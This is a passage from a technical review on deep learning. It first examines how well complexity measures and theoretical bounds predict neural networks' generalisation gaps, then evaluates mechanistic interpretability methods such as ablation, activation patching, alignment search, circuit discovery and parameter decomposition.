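The best measure in the table depends on how far one can shift the weights in the most damaging direction, each in proportion to its size, before training error reaches 10 per cent. Networks that tolerated only small shifts tended to have larger gaps. This measure did slightly better than the noisy copy of the true gap when only one setting changed, but much worse across all pairs, so it is less reliable for comparing networks that differ in several ways at once.

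Low gradient variance at the end of training also correlated with a small generalisation gap, whichever training setting was varied. This fits the account by Liu and colleagues, in which disagreement between the gradients of different examples widens the gap. But Jiang and colleagues varied the training settings, not the measures directly, so even their more careful score is only a correlation. They also tested only small image classifiers.

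### Looking for the worst case

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) argue that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest part. They therefore scored 24 measures by their worst results, because an average can hide a consistent failure.

Each of their test cases compares two training setups that differ in one respect: learning rate, depth, width, training-set size or dataset. For example, one setup might use three layers and the other four. They trained ten networks with each setup, using different random seeds, which gives 100 comparisons between the two. They calculated how often the measure ranked the two networks incorrectly, giving more weight to comparisons where the gap differed more. They dropped cases in which most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

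For each of the 24 measures, Dziugaite and colleagues found at least one case in which every comparison came out wrong, whereas guessing would be wrong only half the time. This test is very demanding, because a measure fails it on a single bad case. None of the measures works everywhere, but some were reliable in a large share of the cases and could still be useful within a limited range.

The failures depended on what had changed between the two setups:

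- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. This isn't automatic, even for a bound of the form $\sqrt{c/m}$ with $m$ training examples, because the complexity term $c$ can grow with the data too. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most cases. A few based on PAC-Bayes bounds did better. For one of these, almost all the failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.
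- **Width.** Only 328 of the 4,000 cases had differences larger than the noise, and every measure was wrong nearly all the time in its worst case.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The last result is surprising because two of the norm-based measures Jiang and colleagues tested had strongly negative correlations with the generalisation gap when the learning rate changed. But the two groups trained different kinds of network. For instance, most networks in the earlier test used dropout, while none in the later test did. So how well a measure seems to predict generalisation depends partly on which networks the researchers compare.

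Dziugaite and colleagues use a simple linear classifier, the support vector machine, to explain how a complexity measure can work in one range and fail in another. The classifier predicts a class from the sign of a weighted sum. Its training rule picks the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A valid bound on its error grows with the norm of those weights. But doubling the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any predictions. The norm is informative only because of how this training rule interacts with the data, so there is no reason to expect it to stay informative when the rule changes.

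### What theory rules out

The Rademacher bound at the start of this report limits the largest generalisation gap over all the functions in a hypothesis space, an approach called uniform convergence. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence can fail even when restricted to the functions that training is likely to produce.

The argument uses inputs with two parts: a signal that determines the label, and noise with a very large number of dimensions. Training a linear classifier on such inputs adds each training example's noise to the weights. This stored noise has almost no effect on new examples, because their noise is unrelated to it, so the classifier does well on them. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example produces a set exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. On this reversed set, the stored noise pushes every prediction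 towards the wrong label and outweighs the signal, so the classifier gets every example wrong.

The classifier therefore has a low true error but misclassifies every example in a dataset that looks typical. A uniform convergence bound has to cover the largest gap between true error and error on a dataset, over all typical datasets and all likely functions, so it has to allow for a gap of nearly 1.

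This rules out uniform convergence as an explanation in that setting, however carefully one narrows the set of functions. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) notes that the theorem concerns a linear classifier, Gaussian data and a specific kind of stochastic gradient descent. The theorem does not apply to bounds that don't rely on uniform convergence.

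Gastpar and colleagues prove a broader limit. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every combination of training algorithm and data distribution. Their proof that this is impossible for large networks can be followed with an example:

1. Take 10,000 images and a network large enough to fit any labelling of them with two classes. Choose the true labels at random, and draw 5,000 training examples from the images.
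2. One algorithm ignores the training data and always outputs the same function. Suppose that by luck this function matches all the true labels. Its error is 0.
3. Another algorithm picks at random from all the functions that fit the training set. It is right on the images it has seen and on about half of the others, so its error is at least about 25 per cent.
4. A bound that uses only the training set and the learned function can't tell these cases apart. In both, its input is a random labelling and a function that fits it perfectly. Any value it gives is at least 12.5 percentage points from one of the two true errors.

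The general theorem applies when the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension. Any estimate of this kind is then off by at least about 12.5 points for roughly half of the algorithm-distribution pairs in the proof.

An estimate of true error can also use a full description of the training algorithm. This works for an algorithm that always produces the same output, because its training error is a good estimate of its true error. But Gastpar and colleagues show that no algorithm can both learn certain kinds of function well and have an error that is easy to estimate for every distribution.

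The main example is parity, the task with the switches and the light bulb. With fewer examples than switches, several sets of switches can fit the data. Suppose the algorithm prefers sets from a certain family. If the true set belongs to the family, the algorithm may find it and make no errors. If the true set lies outside the family but a set in the family also fits the data, the algorithm picks that wrong set and, as with any wrong set, gets only half the answers right. The training data can be the same in both cases. For a class of algorithms with preferences like this, no method can guarantee an estimate within 25 percentage points of the true error more than 86 per cent of the time. In a version with 11 classes, the corresponding figures are 45 percentage points and 60 per cent.

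These theorems rule out a bound that is accurate in every setting, but not one that is accurate for photographs and ordinary training methods. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions explicitly. The compression guarantees for image classifiers are consistent with the theorems, because those guarantees are informative only when the data allow a short description. The theorems also concern the value of the error, not the ranking of networks, so a bound that is far too high could still rank networks correctly. Gastpar and colleagues believe their result covers many published norm-based and sharpness-based measures, but acknowledge that other researchers may disagree.

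### When the measure changes but the test error doesn't

A measure can also fail by changing a lot when generalisation hardly changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call such measures fragile. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on up to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate.

With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. Switching to Adam, another common optimiser, reduced it to around 0.1, and it no longer fell steadily. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it to between 100,000 and a million, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as training data was added. Test error barely differed between the three setups.

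The learning rate could reverse the apparent effect of label noise on the path norm. When Zhang and Louis trained networks with Adam and randomised more of the labels, the path norm rose at one learning rate and fell at another that differed by a factor of ten.

For a broader comparison, they trained three architectures on two datasets with different learning rates, optimisers, stopping rules and random seeds. They then compared pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. Their instability scores correspond to these typical ratios between the two networks' values:

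| Measure | Typical ratio |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, scaled to each weight's size | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Original PAC-Bayes bound | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | about $10^{28}$ |

The number of parameters is perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on the training settings that were varied, but it predicts generalisation poorly. Stability is therefore necessary but far from sufficient. The original PAC-Bayes bound, for example, was less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which had very different test errors.

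Defenders of these measures can reply that a good measure should change with the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis agree, but only for changes that affect the network's predictions or test error. Two networks with the same test error can make different mistakes, so some of the swings in the path norm might reflect differences between the learned functions.

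Another of their experiments avoids this objection. Some networks have normalisation layers that cancel out the overall scale of the weights. For these, Zhang and Louis prove that steadily raising the learning rate, with a matching schedule for weight decay, produces exactly the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with larger and larger weights. If the weights grow by an extra 0.1 per cent at each step, they are about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps. On MNIST, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed almost flat. Here the measures clearly changed because of how the network stores its function, not because of the function itself.

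Zhang and Louis also criticise the compression bound by Lotfi and colleagues. They found that the compressed network's training error was large and made up much of the bound, and that the complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew. The large training error is the more serious problem, because the bound may then mostly measure how much accuracy the network loses when it is compressed. The flat complexity term is less worrying, because the description of a fixed rule doesn't grow with the training set.

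### Keeping sharpness and complexity apart

The PAC-Bayes and sharpness bounds that Jiang and colleagues tested combine the size of the weights with the size of the perturbation the network can tolerate. Removing the size of the weights made little difference to the results, which suggested that weight size added nothing useful. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that the formula for combining the two quantities was at fault, so they kept them separate.

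The method compares two networks only if one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other, so it makes no prediction when one is sharper and the other is more complex. The network that is lower on both measures should have the smaller generalisation gap. The contradiction rate is the share of compared pairs in which it doesn't, and guessing would give a rate of about 50 per cent.

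Cheng and colleagues tested four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. The two choices that mattered most were the size of the perturbation used to measure sharpness, and whether complexity meant the norm of the weights or the norm of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Classical sharpness describes the curvature of the loss for infinitesimal changes to the weights, but they also tried random noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size. The output norm is the same for any weights that compute the same function.

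These are some of the contradiction rates:

| Networks | Tiny changes, weight norm | Large changes, weight norm | Large changes, output norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Several architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Several architectures and optimisers pooled | 64.6% | 27.0% | 6.6% |
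| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |

Measuring sharpness with larger changes helped in most settings. The weight norm worked well for some individual architectures but poorly when Cheng and colleagues pooled several, while the output norm worked in both cases. The exception was WideResNet without batch normalisation, where even the best of the 16 combinations was wrong for 27.7 per cent of the pairs. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would solve this or a third factor is missing.

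These results are more encouraging than the earlier ones, but they come from an easier test. The contradiction rate is an average that leaves out pairs on which the two measures disagree, so a low rate doesn't show that the combination would pass the worst-case test of Dziugaite and colleagues.

Cheng and colleagues also define the gap as a difference in loss rather than error. Networks with larger outputs are usually more confident, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalises a confident mistake more than a less confident one. Two networks could therefore make the same number of mistakes but have different gaps in loss. This may partly explain the output norm's success.

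### How often random weights fit the data

Zhang and Louis instead propose avoiding the problems of weight-based measures by ignoring the trained weights completely. Their preferred measure is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a network with random weights labels the whole training set correctly. It builds on the argument by Valle Pérez and colleagues that simple functions take up most of parameter space. If the marginal likelihood is relatively high, the data suit the architecture's built-in biases, and the network should generalise well.

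For two-class problems, the resulting PAC-Bayes bound is

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) < \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln\frac{1}{\gamma}}{m-1}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error on new data, $m$ is the number of training examples and $P(S)$ is the marginal likelihood of the training set $S$. The bound can fail because of an unlucky training set, with probability at most $\delta$, or an unlucky choice of function, with probability at most $\gamma$.

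Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.05, and random weights fit the training set with probability $e^{-1000}$. Even though this probability is tiny, the bound limits the error to about 9.7 per cent. With random labels, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible labellings, so the average probability of fitting one is $2^{-10{,}000}$. The bound is then about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. So, unlike the size of the hypothesis space, this measure can distinguish real labels from random ones.

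Such probabilities are too small to estimate by drawing random weights, so Zhang and Louis use a Gaussian process, which corresponds to an infinitely wide version of the network. As in the tests by Valle Pérez and colleagues, the bound ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order. It also roughly matched how quickly the error fell on each dataset as the training set grew, and it rose steadily as they randomised more of the labels.

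They also tested it by shuffling the pixels of MNIST images:

| Pixels | Fully connected: test error | Fully connected: bound | ResNet-50: test error | ResNet-50: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 3% | 14.2% | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| Same shuffle for training and test images | about 3% | 14.2% | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| Independent random shuffles | 49–50% | 53.2% | 44–46% | 50.4% |

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, which treats all pixels alike, but makes the task harder for a convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring pixels. The bound reflects this difference. The path norm of ResNet-50, by contrast, varied between 0.016 and about 3,375 in these experiments, depending partly on the optimiser and the stopping rule.

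This is good evidence that a complexity measure can predict which datasets a given architecture will generalise well on, but not that it can predict which of several networks will generalise best when they differ only in how they were trained. The bound ignores the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of training, so it gives all such networks the same value. Changing most of the settings that Jiang and colleagues varied would not affect it. The bound also applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, which may differ from the one that training finds.

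The Gaussian process also can't represent feature learning, in which the hidden units come to respond to useful patterns during training. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, ran into a similar limit with a different measure. Takeuchi's criterion, which dates from 1976, estimates the gap in loss as

$$\operatorname{Tr}(H^{-1}C)$$

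where $H$ describes the curvature of the loss and $C$ describes how the gradients vary between examples. With a single parameter, this is just the gradient noise divided by the curvature, so noise does the most harm in flat directions, where little holds the parameter in place.

Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four datasets. Approximations of the criterion correlated well with the generalisation gap when the networks were close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its features barely change during training. The correlation disappeared outside that regime. Their theory predicts this, because the criterion assumes a single best setting of the parameters, and networks that learn features generally don't have one.

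### Why these failures don't point to particular units

Many weight-based measures fail because they depend on how a network's weights represent its function, so their failure is not evidence that particular parameters or units govern generalisation. Explanations based on individual weights can have the same problem, since rescaling a hidden unit changes which weights are largest. And the marginal-likelihood bound ranks the datasets correctly using a Gaussian process, which has no trained units.

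Measures based on units need to pass the same tests. Morcos and colleagues found a strong rank correlation between robustness to ablation and test accuracy, but their networks differed in several training settings at once. Jiang and colleagues' depth example shows how such a correlation can be misleading. A stricter test would change one setting at a time and look for cases in which the more robust network generalises worse. It would be most informative on tasks where trained networks do better than their infinitely wide versions, because feature learning probably accounts for part of that advantage, and the marginal-likelihood bound can't explain it.

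## Can the parts that matter be located, and is the answer unique?

Researchers have to find particular parts of a network before they can test whether those parts govern generalisation. They usually look for them by changing something inside a trained network and measuring the effect on its output. The methods differ in what they change, which affects what their results can show.

### Three ways to ablate a part

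*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of ablation. Zero ablation replaces a part's output with zero, mean ablation with its average output over a dataset, and interchange ablation, which other researchers call resample ablation, with its output for a different input.

Suppose a hidden unit's output always lies between 9 and 11, with an average of 10. During training, the later layers have adapted to receiving about 10 from it. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, so accuracy may collapse even if the unit barely distinguishes one input from another. Mean ablation sets it to 10, which removes only the variation between 9 and 11. Resampling might replace a 9 with an 11, a value the unit does produce, but one that may not fit the rest of the network's activations on the current input.

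A fall in accuracy after mean or resample ablation suggests that the network uses information the part carries about the input. After zero ablation, a fall may mean only that later layers depend on the part's usual level of output. In each case, the result applies to the inputs the researchers tested.

### Rewinding a layer

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) rewound one module at a time, resetting its weights to their values at the start of training or at an earlier point in it, and left the other modules trained. They then measured test error without further training. If the error barely rises, the network can do without what the module learned. It may still need the module itself, because a module rewound to the start still passes signals through its random initial weights.

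The first experiment used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained to classify MNIST digits. Rewinding the first layer to its initial weights did severe damage, but rewinding any one of the others did almost none. The distance a layer's weights had moved during training did not clearly predict the damage. Replacing any layer's weights with fresh random values, however, reduced accuracy to chance, presumably because the trained layers had adapted to the particular random values that the other layers started with.

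In VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the sensitive layers were again near the input. In ResNets, which are divided into stages, they were mostly near the start of each stage. Many of the other ResNet blocks could even be given new random weights without much harm to performance, probably because a skip connection carries each block's input around it unchanged.

The table gives test errors in per cent. The third column is the average after rewinding one block at a time, leaving out the first block of each stage. For the last two columns, the researchers trained new networks in which all of those blocks either stayed at their random starting weights or were absent:

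| Network and data | Trained normally | One block rewound | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet152 didn't need most of its blocks if it was trained without them. On ImageNet, a harder task, removing them lowered accuracy by almost ten points, while keeping them with random weights lowered it by only four. The smaller ResNet50, however, did better on ImageNet with the blocks removed than with random weights in them.

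The number of sensitive layers depended on both the network and the task. In fully connected networks, the upper layers became easier to rewind as the network got wider, though less so on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) reports a similar pattern in speech recognition, where larger models had more layers that could take random weights without much harm. The layers that tolerated random weights became clearly distinct from the sensitive ones only later in training.

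Zhang and colleagues argue that a large network on an easy task limits its own complexity by relying on few layers. Later work on module criticality developed this idea into a complexity measure. But Zhang and colleagues reported test error without comparing it with training error, so their results show which layers the network needs to classify images, not which ones affect the generalisation gap.

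### Swapping activity between two inputs

Activation patching tests whether a part of the network carries a particular piece of information. The researcher runs the network on one input and stores the part's output, then runs it on a second input and records the answer. The researcher then repeats the second run, replacing the part's output with the stored one, and checks whether the answer moves towards the one for the first input.

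Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that recognises sounds from images of their frequencies. While the network processed the sound of rain, they replaced the output of its first feed-forward module (a block that processes each position separately) with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed. Replacing the output of the second or third feed-forward module instead also changed the prediction. A successful replacement therefore shows that a part carries enough information to change the prediction, but other parts may as well.

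The information may also lie along a direction that doesn't match any single unit. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

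The output is $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$, and a positive value means "true". The network gets all four possible inputs right.

A researcher who thinks the first hidden unit stores the first input can test this by running the network on (0, 1) and replacing $h_1$ with its value from a run on (1, 1). If the hypothesis is right, the network should behave as though both inputs were 1 and output "true".

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Answer |
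|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Input (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Input (0, 1) with $h_1$ copied from (1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Input (0, 1) with the direction (0.94, 0.34) copied from (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Copying the unit fails because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. The direction $d = (0.94, 0.34)$ separates them. To read a hidden state along $d$, multiply its two values by 0.94 and 0.34 and add the results. For the input (0, 1) this gives $-0.34 \times 0.94 + 0.94 \times 0.34 = 0$, and for (1, 1) it gives $0.60 \times 0.94 + 1.28 \times 0.34 \approx 1$. In both cases the reading equals the first input. To swap it, the researcher adds the difference between the readings, which is 1, times $d$:

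$$(-0.34,\ 0.94) + 1 \times (0.94,\ 0.34) = (0.60,\ 1.28)$$

The network now answers "true", as it should. The part that stores the first input is a direction across both units.

In real networks nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds it by gradient descent. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be using, with intermediate variables such as "the first input is true". For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm predicts what the network should output if a variable took its value from the other input. In the notation of Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, the swap is

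$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{source}}$ are the network's internal states on the two inputs, and the rows of $Q$ are the directions to swap. The search adjusts $Q$ until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The share of swaps that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. In the original method, researchers had to choose the number of directions by hand, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

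Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether the objects were equal in both of two pairs or in neither. They found directions for whether each pair was equal, with an accuracy of 100 per cent. In a language model that judged whether one sentence implied another, they also found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer examination showed that the directions in the language model simply stored the identities of the two words. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that the researcher's label for a direction best describes what it holds.

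The result also depends on how much freedom the search has. Distributed alignment search allows only straight directions in the internal state. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible transformation and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network then matches any algorithm for the task perfectly. In one experiment, the search reached 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". As training progressed, simpler transformations were enough. A successful swap is evidence about the network only if the search was too limited to build the algorithm on its own.

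### Selecting edges to make a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers need to know which parts pass information to which others. In a transformer, each attention head or feed-forward block adds its output to a shared running total, and later components read from that total. An edge is one component's use of an earlier component's output. Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, has 80,581 edges.

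Patching every edge separately would take a run for each, so attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effects:

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial f}\cdot\bigl(f(\tilde x) - f(x)\bigr)$$

$M$ is a measure of the output, such as the score of the correct answer, and $f(x)$ and $f(\tilde x)$ are the values that the edge carries on two inputs. If the score rises by 2 for each unit increase in the edge's value, and the value would fall from 1.0 to 0.7, the estimated effect is −0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all the edges. The estimates can be badly wrong when a later unit is switched off, because that unit's gradient is zero even if a larger change would switch it on. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimated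 effects.

A slower method, ACDC, tests the edges one at a time. It resamples each edge and removes it permanently if the model's output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a copying task. Across models, the two methods agreed on 28 to 60 per cent of the edges that either chose. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges recovered 79 to 99 per cent. So ranking edges individually may not select a set that works together.

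Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by resampling everything outside it and measuring how much accuracy remains, and whether it is necessary by resampling the circuit itself. But many published tests of sufficiency keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the method had rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this looser test raised the accuracy of small core circuits by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore seem to explain a behaviour that depends heavily on edges outside it.

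### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is a way to look for parts in a network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few components as possible.

Later versions build the components from rank-one pieces, each of which reads the input along one direction and writes its output along another. A layer that copies two numbers can be split into a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second, or into a piece that handles their sum and a piece that handles their difference. Both pairs add up to the same weights, but the requirement to use few pieces can decide between them. If only one of the two numbers is ever non-zero at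 a time, the first split needs one piece per input and the second needs two, so the method selects the first. If the numbers have no such pattern, the requirement doesn't favour either split.

The first method selected the components with the largest estimated effects on each input. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, its successor instead learns to predict which pieces matter. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a stricter test, in a procedure that works roughly as follows:

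1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, possibly more than it has rows or columns.
2. Train a second network to predict which pieces the model needs for each input.
3. Switch off the supposedly unnecessary pieces, fully or partly, in whichever combination does the most damage.
4. Adjust the pieces and the predictions to reduce that damage while keeping the number of necessary pieces small.

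A good result supports a stronger claim than ordinary ablation does, because the model's answer must hold when many pieces are removed at once, even in the worst combination the search can find. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, so a search over individual heads would have missed them. The researchers also edited the weights by hand and changed the model's predictions about emotions in the way they expected.

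However, decompositions from different random seeds agreed only partly, and Bushnaq and colleagues say there may be a whole space of equally good ones. The method also takes a lot of compute, and 67 million parameters is tiny for a language model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the compute needed by recovering only the pieces that handle a chosen set of inputs. Other methods divide the weights according to the gradients of individual examples or the curvature of the loss.

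### Backups hide the importance of a part

The effects of ablating units one at a time can't be treated as shares of a behaviour, because they need not add up to the whole. Suppose a network has two units that both detect fur, and either is enough for it to recognise a cat. Ablating one changes nothing, so each appears to have no effect, but ablating both stops the network recognising cats. If recognition instead passes through three units in a row, ablating any one stops it completely, so each appears responsible for 100 per cent of the behaviour.

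Real networks have backups of this kind. Makou and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues, who ablated important attention heads in a language model and found that other heads compensated by contributing more. This self-repair makes ablation understate what the original heads do in normal operation. Rewinding has the same problem. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that they generally couldn't rewind all the layers together that they could safely rewind one at a time, although they could rewind about half by choosing every other block.

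Testing combinations would reveal backups, but there are too many combinations to test them all. The 784 attention heads of the Qwen model that Bair and colleagues studied form 306,936 pairs and about 80 million groups of three. Parameter decomposition avoids testing every combination by searching for the most damaging one, though the search may miss it.

Backups also make the choice of circuit partly arbitrary. If two edges can each do a job alone, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. A small change in the inputs can change which edge it keeps.

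### Labels that don't carry over between networks

Swapping or rescaling hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, and the 512 hidden units of the small CIFAR-10 network can appear in more than $10^{1166}$ equivalent orders. A claim such as "generalisation depends on these 40 weights" can therefore be true of one trained network without predicting anything about the next one. The claim that the first layer is hard to rewind does predict something about the next network, because every copy has a first layer, and so does a claim about what a unit responds to or how it affects later units.

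### Many explanations for the same behaviour

In their tiny exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues counted 85 circuits that worked perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Starting from an algorithm gave a similar result. Exclusive-or can be described as "at least one input is true, but not both" or as "the first is true and the second false, or the reverse", and the two descriptions require different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues searched for units whose values could represent the steps of two candidate algorithms, and used swaps to check each match. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

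When the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation.

Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, so it is an easy test for a circuit to pass. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. A richer task might therefore leave fewer possibilities, but Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

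They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. An explanation of a network could likewise be useful if it lets people predict and control the network's behaviour, even if other explanations do so too. This defence is adequate for many purposes, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that one particular set of units is responsible for the behaviour.

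### Different circuits, one mechanism

Several circuits might also be different samples of the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues tested this idea on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue sequences such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D", where the letters stand for unrelated words. The researchers drew the words from four bands, based on how common they were in the training data, and from a mixed control set. ACDC produced 75 circuits, using three fresh sets of sequences per band and control for each model.

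The overlap columns below again show the shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit. For the last two columns, Makou and colleagues began with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that appeared only for one band. They then measured the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on that band and on the others:

| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
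|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared less than 40 per cent of their edges, barely more than circuits for different bands did. But edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. In those models, swapping internal states between bands also worked at least 94 per cent of the time.

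The edges that all the circuits shared included most of a copying mechanism known from earlier research. In this mechanism, some attention heads record which word came before each position. Other heads, called induction heads, use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy the word that followed it.

Because these tests might have missed a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to use two separate methods, copying an answer from the prompt when given one cue and using a memorised table when given another. Ablation confirmed that six of the networks used different groups of components for the two methods. In those networks, the edges specific to one method gave no benefit on the other, and the overlap between circuits was 0.21 for different methods, compared with 0.79 for the same method.

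The small advantage on the same band was statistically significant in every model with resampling ablation, but not with mean ablation, and it almost disappeared with zero ablation. However, zero ablation left the larger models close to chance, where a real advantage would be hard to detect. With mean ablation, only 66 per cent of the benefit from the largest model's edges carried over to other bands, so the data don't rule out some specialisation.

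This is a good reply to the objection that circuits differ between extractions, but a weaker one to the results of Méloux and colleagues, who found conflicting interpretations of the same circuit as well as different circuits. Showing that two circuits are interchangeable doesn't reveal which algorithm they carry out. Circuits that share a component may also use it for different computations. Makou and colleagues cite a study by Franco and colleagues in which the same attention head carried different signals for different sentence patterns.

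### What would count as the same part

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways to match parts across models. Matching parts may have the same function, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. A claim about a part may hold across models in one of these respects but not in another.

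Trott tested two of them, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. The study covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. At 16 points in training, Trott measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token. Strong heads of this kind emerged at similar times in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in larger models. Their positions varied much more, both between seeds and between sizes. Trott notes that measuring where heads attend isn't enough to establish what they do.

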